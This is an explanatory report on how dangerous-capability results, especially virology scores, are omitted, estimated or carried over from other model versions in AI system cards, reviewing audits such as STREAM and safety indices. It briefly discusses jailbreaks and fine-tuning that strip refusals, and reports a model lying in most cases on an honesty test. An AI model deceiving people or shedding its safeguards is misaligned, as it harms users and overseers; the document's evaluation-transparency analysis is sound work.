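# Estimating or Omitting Dangerous-Capability Results in AI Model Reports

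## How a safety figure comes to be missing from a model report

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a document, called a model card or system card, on what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks turned up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such documents, uses the general term "model report" for both. Much of a model report is ordinary performance data, but some covers abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

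Suppose a developer is about to release Model B, the successor to Model A, and one row of its results table looks like this:

| Test | Human virologists | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 200 questions, % correct | 60 | 47 | |

The row is invented, but it resembles real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, has an entry for "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". In a test of this kind, the model reads a short account of a laboratory experiment and answers questions about what went wrong. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found virology questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio in the 2025 reports of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

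Such a test, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, measures whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. The developer in the example has a written policy that calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. For virology, the threshold is the ability to give an untrained person expert-quality help in the laboratory. Before testing, the developer decided that a score below 55% would be strong evidence that a model falls short of the threshold, and that a score of 55% or more would call for further tests. Model A scored 47%, below the cutoff. Model B's score would determine whether it needs further tests, but its cell in the table is empty.

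A line like the one at 55% often gives strong evidence only when a score falls on one side of it. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score under 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test rules out expert-level skill, because answering the questions is easier than helping with real bench work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only minor evidence of that skill. Some developers publish no line. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision.

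The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which the model computes longest before answering, to get an upper bound. It tests for disallowed content at the lowest setting because most people use the model that way. A virology score from the lowest setting would be a real measurement, but a reader could learn little from it about what a determined user could get out of the model.

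### From two pages to two hundred

Model cards were originally much smaller. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one- to two-page records to accompany trained models, covering their intended uses and their test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper's two worked examples were a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments.

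Today's reports are far longer and devote a good deal of space to severe harm. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* counts 14 pages in Google's model card for that model and 217 in the accompanying safety report. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns 28 such reports into trading cards so that people can compare them and find the gaps, counts about 28,000 words in the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for two levels of biological capability, High and Critical. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original format does not prescribe how a developer should link each capability to the test, the prompting and the scoring behind it.

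### Who uses the number

The developer is the first to use dangerous-capability results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a typical decision. The company treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones, and deploys it with the expanded biological safeguards that two earlier models had. Governments read the results too. OpenAI showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launch and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of partners.

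Outside specialists also examine these reports. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Stephen Turner (2026) reviews sixteen pages of biology results and identifies tests he had not seen before, including one built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and other outsiders need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. They say the need is greatest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer often cannot withdraw such a model after release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, has roughly forty pages on safety.

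A virology score is one of the few inputs these readers have, but none of them can infer the level of risk from the score alone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that the same model can create very different risks in the hands of a novice and of a trained expert, because the remaining obstacles (materials, equipment, money) matter as much as what the model supplies.

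### Why the cell is empty

A figure may be missing because nobody ran the test, sometimes by deliberate choice. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind reported five tests from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out two because internet access raised security concerns. Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and put its effort into biology. The test may also be unsuitable for the model. If some of the 200 questions include photographs and Model B reads only text, the developer cannot run the whole test. It could report a text-only version, as xAI did for Grok 4, but that score would be for a different set of questions.

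The developer may have run the test on another version of the model. "Model B" is a product name that several systems may share, such as snapshots from different points in training, copies with and without safeguards, and updates after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* labels its models by month because the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol went into ChatGPT while the July version stayed in OpenAI's coding product. Versions can differ greatly, in either direction. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Mowshowitz notes that the outside evaluator METR received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

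A safety figure may be missing because the test was still running when the model was released. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how tight the schedule can be. It got access on 26 October 2026, received new launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later, on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio's public summary came out on 2 December. A study that has to recruit virologists would be hard to fit into such a schedule. Developers sometimes plan for the delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a 17-page model card in which the developer promises a detailed technical report only after the whole 2.5 series becomes generally available.

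A finished test can also fail to give a usable figure. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of a misconfiguration. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic thought might have come from the surrounding software rather than the model. Refusals can make a score misleading too. Suppose Model B declines 60 of the 200 virology questions and gets 98 of the other 140 right. If the scorer counts refusals as wrong answers, the result is 49%, well below the developer's threshold, but the model scored 70% on the questions it answered. The developer can't honestly publish either figure without explanation.

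A developer may also have a result but withhold it, either because it fears the details would help an attacker or because it doesn't want to publish a bad number. Meta stated that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but the Future of Life Institute found no methods, scope or risk classification in what Meta disclosed. Where secrecy is justified, a developer can redact the figure and obtain an attestation, which is a statement by an independent body that it has seen the withheld material.

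Outsiders can't tell these causes apart. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the accompanying system card covered only a sibling model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post acknowledges that OpenAI might have tested Pro internally. It expresses a willingness to bet "significant money" that Pro had not been tested as thoroughly as Thinking, but could not confirm this.

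### What the developer can print

Whatever the cause of a missing result, the developer has several options. It can leave the result out without saying so (a silent omission), or say that the result is missing and why (a declared omission). It can print an estimate and label it as one. The estimate might be a proxy result, measured on a different version of the model; an imputed score, calculated from other tests; or a bound, a minimum or maximum that should hold for the true figure under stated assumptions. The developer can also classify the risk without giving a number. The classification is precautionary if it treats the model as having reached the threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out. Or the developer can hold the model back until the test is done, if its legal duties permit.

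For Model B the cell might then read as follows.

| Response | Entry under "Model B" |
|---|---|
| Silent omission | Nothing, or the whole row disappears |
| Declared omission | "No result: testing was still under way at release" |
| Labelled estimate | "About 54 (46 to 62). Estimated from two other biology tests, not measured" |
| Classification without a figure | "No score. We treat Model B as having reached the virology threshold and have applied stronger safeguards" |
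| Delayed release | No report for now; six weeks later, "53 (95% interval 46 to 60), measured on the released version" |

Developers also mix these. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview combined a High classification in biology and cybersecurity with a restricted release and continued testing.

A reader who skims a table of modest scores may well mistake a missing result for another low one. A low score means that the model attempted the questions and did badly, which is reassuring if the elicitation was good, but a blank gives no reassurance. The opposite mistake can also happen. If a score is only 49% because the model refused 60 questions, it looks like a finding about ability, which the test failed to measure.

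The ranges for the estimate and the late measurement in the table have different origins, although both are about fifteen points wide, surround a number in the low fifties, and include the developer's line at 55. The measurement's range reflects sampling error. If Model B gets 106 of 200 questions right, it scores 53%. If those questions are treated as a random sample of all the virology questions one might ask, the standard error is the square root of 0.53 × 0.47 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that far on each side. With 800 questions, the interval would be half as wide.

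The developer estimated Model B's virology score at 54 by adding seven points to Model A's 47, because Model B beat Model A by an average of seven points on two other biology tests. The range of eight points either way is the largest error the developer found when it tried the same method on older models. Adding questions to the other tests would barely improve the estimate, because its main weakness is the assumption that virology skill rose as much as the other skills. If the developer had trained Model B heavily on virology papers, the true score could be 75, and the developer could not tell from this calculation.

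The case for estimating is that the release is going ahead anyway, and users, governments and rival labs will form some view of Model B's virology skill. The developer can form a better one because it has the training records and all the other test results. An entry of "about 54" warns readers that the model may be over the threshold of 55, which is a reason to tighten safeguards now. If the weights are going public, a precise figure six weeks later may come too late to act on. Once the real score arrives, readers can also see how far off the developer's estimate was, whereas a blank gives them nothing to check. According to the LessWrong post on GPT-5.4 Pro, releasing a model without public safety results also leaves researchers with a false picture of current risks.

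One reason to omit an estimate is that readers can mistake it for a measured result. If somebody copies "54" into a comparison chart without the words "not measured", it will soon be taken for Model B's virology score. The developer that chose the method also has a commercial interest in a figure under 55. A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the new model resembles the old one, which is the main thing a dangerous-capability test on a new model is meant to check. The calculation is therefore least able to detect a sudden jump in virology skill, which is what readers most need to know about. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also warns that developers may treat complete documentation as evidence of good testing, which it is not. A full table would make Model B look better tested than it is, and might reduce the pressure to run the 200 questions.

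## What audits of published reports find missing

If a developer drops the whole virology row from a results table, readers have no empty cell to notice. To find that kind of gap, an outsider needs a list of what a report should contain. For its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute made a grid of eight companies and four areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and scheming, which covers deception and hidden goals. In each cell, it noted what the developer had disclosed about tests of its leading model, or wrote "Not Mentioned".

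Those words appear in 15 of the 32 cells. Twelve of the 15 belong to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two to Meta and one to xAI. Automated AI research has the most gaps, with nothing from five of the eight companies. The filled cells vary widely in detail. For biological and chemical risk, Meta's cell names no specific test, while Anthropic's lists six tests or groups of tests and notes that the company also published cutoffs and baselines.

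The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Six of its 37 indicators concern risk assessment, including dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, and trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F. xAI still had no data on automated AI research. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so a low grade might mean poor testing, or decent testing that the company did not disclose.

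### Checking one test at a time

An outsider uses STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, to check each test in a model report for the details a reader needs to interpret it. The current version covers only sets of questions or tasks on chemistry and biology, and excludes trials with human participants and exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

The standard is based on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors. The three lead authors separately extended that checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the combined draft after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final draft to score two real model reports, and the authors clarified the wording based on that test. The finished version has 28 criteria in six groups.

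| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test bears on; scores that would rule a capability in or out; a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompting, tools and computing limits |
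| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have overturned it; time available to consider the results |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when another model does. Three apply when there is a human baseline, and two when there isn't. So normally at most 23 criteria apply to a single test, and 20 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

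Each criterion has a minimum requirement and usually some further detail needed for full credit. A developer earns half a point for meeting the whole minimum, a full point for also providing all or most of that further detail, and otherwise nothing. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer that leaves out the human scores gets no credit for them even if the paper that introduced the test includes them. The exception is hazardous details, which a developer can withhold without penalty if it obtains an attestation. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

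Suppose Model B's developer has finished the virology test and prints "53%" in the cell with no other detail. The figure may be accurate, but it would fail most of the criteria that matter when a result is uncertain.

The developer would need to add a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% interval of 46 to 60, to earn half a point. For the full point, it would also need to report the number of runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and a single run may score unusually high. McCaslin and colleagues' example of a good answer gives an average of 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1 to 52.5, from ten runs of the whole test.

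A report of Model B's 53% score should at minimum state whether the tested version is identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested only some other version, full credit requires an estimate of how far the two differ in capability. McCaslin and colleagues concede that nobody has an established method for this, and they accept a brief description in words. A separate criterion covers refusals. Model B declined 60 of its 200 questions, so the report would need to disclose this and describe any attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

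A reader also needs to know how the developer would have interpreted a different score. For full credit, the developer must give the ranges that count as evidence for or against the dangerous capability, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. Model B's developer had set its threshold at 55% in advance. Someone who sees only "53%" and a reassuring conclusion can't rule out that the developer raised the threshold from 50% after seeing the result.

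The falsification criterion applies the same idea to the conclusion about the whole model. The developer has to describe the evidence that would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, state whether it registered those conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible outsider. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a model moves up a risk tier if it meets three of five conditions, one of which is that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. A condition this specific makes it awkward for the developer to reinterpret bad results afterwards.

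The developer should state how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release, because even an accurate score may have no influence on the decision if it arrives the night before launch. McCaslin and colleagues note that safety staff had only hours or days in some past releases.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time, so they provide little evidence about developers that report less thoroughly. The reviewers had also helped write the standard they applied.

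For most tests, two reviewers scored the report separately and recorded their reasons. All three reviewers then settled any disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one reviewer made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The reviewers sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them. The counts below combine full and half points.

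| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory procedures | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 | 22 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench subset (the report's highest count) | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a weapons-knowledge test (the report's highest count) | 5 | 19 |

The reviewers also combined the best treatment of each criterion from any of the three reports. This composite at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight, better than any real test. Much of the missing material was therefore of a kind that at least one competitor had already published.

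The virology test is a good example because all three reports include a version of it. A reader needs both human scores and labelled confidence intervals to tell whether a model has overtaken human virologists, but each report gave only one of the two. Google DeepMind left out the human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the labelled intervals.

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the model's capability level was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They acknowledge that their comparison is flawed because the virologists took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Even so, Google DeepMind's chart gave readers no indication that the model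 might match experts.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete falsification conditions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine to produce a different conclusion.

The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. The set is also small. If we treat the questions as a random sample, a score near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

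Reed and colleagues can only suggest reasons for these gaps. Developers might fear helping attackers, regard their elicitation methods as commercially valuable, or worry that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test. The last worry is a weak reason to publish no questions at all, since one example reveals very little of the test. Security doesn't fully explain the gaps either, because OpenAI had published partly redacted questions in 2024.

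The developers' own statements are fairly general. McCaslin and colleagues quote a 2025 commitment from Anthropic to release "key information" about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". OpenAI similarly promises to report the scope of testing, the evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasoning for deploying the model. Neither commitment covers sample questions or confidence intervals, so a developer could meet its own commitment and still score poorly on STREAM. Google DeepMind was more specific when it cited security as its reason for leaving out two RE-Bench tests.

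### Scores with and without safeguards

Leaving out how refusals affected a score can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose the released Model B scores 49% on the virology test because it refuses 60 questions, while a version trained not to refuse scores 68%. If the developer's cutoff is 55%, the published result will fall above or below it depending on which score the developer reports.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The 49% alone would suggest that Model B needs no further tests. But a user who finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model past its safeguards) gets something closer to the 68% model, as does a thief who steals a copy without safeguards or a customer who trains the refusals away through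 the developer's own fine-tuning service. If the developer releases the weights, anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away. And because people keep finding new jailbreaks, even a careful test of the protected model gives only a minimum for the harm it could do.

The 68% alone is also misleading. Readers can get an idea from it of how much Model B could help, but not of whether the safeguards would stop it. If the safeguards hold up under attack, a restricted release through the developer's own servers might be reasonable, although publishing the weights would not. If they fail, Bowen and colleagues would want stronger protection before any release. They consider both tests useful even when the unprotected model is harmless, because weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about its more capable successor.

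A review of company reports on models from 2024 found that developers rarely published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without specifying how often it refused, and gave no results for the version with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, at a time when customers could fine-tune the model on any data they liked. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without specifying which version it had tested. Even in Meta's more detailed cybersecurity study, the model that supposedly had no guardrails kept refusing requests.

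Bowen and colleagues also found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, perhaps because companies gave them no others. A recent exception is SecureBio, which had an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced safeguards.

A model does not always score higher without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing may damage its abilities. A developer that publishes only the score without safeguards as a worst case could therefore understate the risk.

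### Gaps across thousands of models

*Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results from 30 organizations, gathered automatically from existing databases. Most of the results concern ordinary performance rather than dangerous capabilities, but they show how little context AI scores usually come with.

For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the record lacks at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the evaluator allowed in the answers. The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation the project looks for. Where the database holds both a developer's result and an outsider's for the same test, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the repeatability fields and developers 0.0%. The developers' figure may partly reflect how records reach the database, since a setting that appears only in a long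 PDF could easily be missed.

Few published scores have been checked by a second party, which limits how far a lone safety score can be trusted. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In the few cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time, though some of those differences will come from prompts and settings rather than mistakes.

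*A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, by the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, describes an absent field as "a claim not made" and doesn't treat it as an error. That is a sensible way to read Model B's report. If the developer doesn't mention refusals, a reader should not assume that there were none or that the developer is hiding sixty of them.

*Evaluation Cards* also explains that its team preferred automatic collection to another form because filling in documentation by hand duplicates work evaluators have already done for the model report, and few have done so in the past. The paper describes STREAM and *EvalCards* as partial reporting frameworks that don't store data from individual test runs. Automatic collection, however, can find only what somebody has published in a usable form. A database can record that a prompt is missing, but someone has to read the report to notice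 that a developer's conclusion depends on a cutoff it never disclosed.

Academic researchers are no better at reporting uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper also audits the public evidence on ten models, and recommends reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately rather than combining them into a single safety score. This is a fair objection to letter grades like the Future of Life Institute's, under which a company that runs weak tests and one that runs strong tests but doesn't disclose them can both get a D.

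### Full marks for a weak test

STREAM has the opposite limitation, because it grades only disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They hope full disclosure will let readers find the flaws themselves.

This doesn't always work in time. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no more dangerous than the old one. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues cite this case to argue that developers should flag any departure from a test's standard method. But SecureBio published its recommended method only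 after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had no standard to depart from. Even if OpenAI had reported every detail on the checklist, including intervals, readers would still have seen two identical scores.

The easier version had probably become too easy to distinguish the two models, which is a common problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart.

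A checklist can also be too harsh. STREAM's single-document rule is meant to give readers all the evidence in one place, but some of what it counts as missing may have been published elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 grid includes an example from another field of risk. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the methods for its scheming tests, but a separate research paper described them. The Institute gave the company credit for that paper, but a STREAM-style rule would not.

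STREAM grades only the tests a report contains, which is its most serious weakness for anyone looking for silent omissions. If Model B's developer deletes the virology row, the report loses no points. It may even look better, because a report with one well-documented test will have a cleaner scorecard than one with six tests and patchy notes. An auditor can guard against this by listing the tests in the developer's previous report and in its competitors' reports before opening the new one.

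## Using one version's results for another

Even when a report includes a virology score, an auditor needs to know which version of the model was tested. Suppose Model B's developer tested a snapshot from three weeks before release and reported the result under "Model B". That figure is a proxy result, but it is easy to mistake for a result for the released version because the developer did run the test.

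One version's results can stand in for another's if the changes between them could not have moved the score across the developer's cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 55% on a 200-question test, and the developer tested a snapshot of the model and then trained it for three more weeks. If the snapshot scored 44%, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 51%. The top is four points below the cutoff, and the extra training could plausibly add that much. If the snapshot scored 30%, the interval ends at about 36%, which leaves 19 points of room.

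Which version is stronger also matters. A low score from a version more capable than the released one is reassuring about both. METR's early copy of Claude Mythos 5.2 could have given such a result for AI research. Testing a weaker version and getting a low score provides much less evidence about the released model.

Developers can't use a standard correction to estimate one version's results from another's, because the gap between versions varies from test to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes SecureBio's results for two versions of gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. The first dates from 13 July, and the second, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse, dates from 26 July. On a test about human pathogens, the first scored 53.7% and the second 42.9%. On a molecular biology test, they scored 48.0% and 48.2%. SecureBio ran each test ten times and saw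 few or no refusals, so neither chance nor refusals can easily explain the eleven-point gap on pathogens.

### An earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model in training. Developers may test a nearly finished checkpoint while they continue training the model.

OpenAI (2024) released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card that named no checkpoint. The card warned only that exact figures for the model in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and other factors. Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on some of OpenAI's tests. Mowshowitz collected the exchange that followed in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company had run its dangerous-capability tests, which it calls preparedness evaluations, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.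 Asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the current version and revised the card, Roon replied that rapid progress meant writing more of these cards, and that the tests were more for certifying that models are not dangerous than for showcasing capabilities.

That defence doesn't work. A test can show that a released model isn't dangerous only if the tested version was at least roughly as capable, and Roon's point was that it was less capable.

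On 19 December OpenAI added a section on the scope of testing. The revised card (OpenAI, 2024) names two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI had run the ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusing disallowed requests, on the release version. The preparedness evaluations and the external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for harmful behaviour, used the near-final version. OpenAI described the changes between the two as "incremental post-training improvements" in following formats and instructions, with the same base model, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

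By then, the omission had already misled Mowshowitz, a careful reader. He had assumed that the refusal results came from the wrong version and that METR's results, which appear with the external red teaming, came from the right one. The revised card indicates the opposite in both cases. Readers who suspect that some results came from another version, but can't tell which, may discount the sound results and trust the doubtful ones.

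OpenAI's reason for carrying the results over is also weaker than it looks, because poor instruction following was probably lowering o1's scores on dangerous-capability tests. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were likely spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. Suppose o1 failed 60 of 100 tasks, and 42 of those failures were spurious. If better instruction following fixed half of the 42, the score would rise from 40 to 61 without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI could have checked for this effect by rerunning some of the agent tasks on the release version, but the added section includes no such comparison.

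The revised card was also out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which a footnote excludes from the card. OpenAI's practice improved afterwards. Its card for o3-mini the following month included a list of tested checkpoints from the start, and its *Deployment safety* page now has addenda for several updated GPT-6 models.

A developer can disclose a proxy but tell readers very little about it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states in one sentence that xAI conducted all its evaluations on "a near-final release checkpoint". xAI doesn't describe what changed afterwards. The checkpoint scored 54.5% on the text-only part of SecureBio's virology test and solved 30% of the 40 hacking challenges in the CyBench benchmark. xAI concludes that Grok 4 Fast "approaches but remains below" the dual-use capabilities of the larger Grok 4. Because the two models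 are close, a small improvement after the checkpoint could reverse that ranking. The card gives neither Grok 4's scores nor any margin of error, so readers can't work out how much improvement that would take.

In the same card, xAI reused its Grok 4 assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks without changes. The proxy here is a different model altogether, a practice the EU addresses in its rule on "similarly safe or safer" models.

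### The same model with more computing time

Even if the tested and released versions have identical parameters, the way a developer runs them can change the results. On a test of honesty under pressure, Grok 4 Fast lied 47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63% of the time when it didn't. Adding a short instruction to be truthful cut those rates to 21% and 54%.

OpenAI describes GPT-5's Pro version as gpt-5-thinking run with "parallel test time compute", which means the system works through several lines of reasoning at the same time before it answers. Because the underlying model is the same, OpenAI determined that the safety results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests.

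OpenAI made an exception for biology. It explained that parallel computing can raise performance on some evaluations and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold, so it ran the biological tests on Pro too. This is a sensible way to limit testing, since a few extra points matter most near a threshold. OpenAI was also conceding that gpt-5-thinking's results might not represent Pro's. It treated the model as High in biology with or without the parallel setting. The card charts Pro's biology results, but the commentary doesn't discuss them separately, although it places every tested model below the experts' consensus score on two of the five tests.

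OpenAI announced no such exception for cybersecurity, where gpt-5-thinking fell short of the High threshold. Yet two results in the same card suggest that computing time matters there too. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking at attacking simulated networks, and OpenAI said this was probably because the larger model typically made shorter attempts. ChatGPT agent, an older OpenAI system, had failed all 16 attempts at one of the network scenarios in its original tests, but it succeeded once when OpenAI gave it 30 attempts for the GPT-5 card. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, the chance of 16 failures in a row was (29/30)^16, or 58%, so the original result did not show that the task was beyond it.

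### Why an average score can't settle it

Suppose the standard model averages 30% with one attempt per task, and a Pro version makes eight independent attempts at each task and always recognises a correct one. Pro's score depends on how the standard model's success rate varies from task to task.

| How the standard model averages 30% | One attempt | Eight attempts, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
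| A 30% chance on every task | 30% | 94% |
| Certain on 10% of tasks, a 50% chance on another 40%, no chance on the rest | 30% | 50% |
| Certain on 30% of tasks, no chance on the rest | 30% | 30% |

In the top row, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.7^8, or about 0.06, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.94. In the bottom row, further attempts only repeat the same successes and failures. A report that gives only the average is consistent with all three rows.

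Perfect selection is realistic for some tests. In a capture-the-flag hacking challenge, the model has to find a hidden string of text, and finding the string proves that the attempt worked. A virology answer can't be checked this way, and if the system chooses an answer by majority vote, extra computing can lower the score. Suppose the model with a 30% chance on every question gives the same wrong answer to a question each time it fails. A vote among eight attempts, with ties broken at random, is then right only about 13% of the time. However, a system that combines good parts of several failed attempts might solve tasks that no single attempt would. The phrase "parallel test time compute" doesn't specify which of these methods Pro uses.

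A developer can avoid much of the problem by scoring repeated attempts. For its capture-the-flag tests on GPT-5, OpenAI reported pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. That figure is a much better guide to what Pro could do than a single-attempt average.

### The missing report for GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, the same day as the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*. The card's account of capability tests doesn't mention Pro, even to call Thinking's scores a proxy for Pro's. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had at least explained why it was relying on the standard model's results.

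*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that Pro was the strongest available system but had no public safety results. It compares Pro's published scores with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Pro led on four of five benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Pro scored 83.3%, Gemini 77.1% and Claude 68.8%. The paper uses such results to estimate a missing one, inferring that Pro would probably also lead on SecureBio's virology test.

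They had come across the issue by accident. While running a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, they used GPT-5.2 Pro in place of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed "quite a high uplift". Without tools, Pro scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's later score with tools. They looked for an official result to check this against and found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. Their median guess was that the best system for dual-use biology had been on sale for at least two months without published safety tests.

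The evidence doesn't show how much the extra computing added. The five-benchmark table compares Pro with competitors' models but omits GPT-5.4 Thinking, so readers can't use it to judge whether Thinking's results are a good proxy for Pro's. The LAB-Bench result is more relevant, but the post gives no score for GPT-5.2 Thinking alongside it. The critics also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI runs filters around its models.

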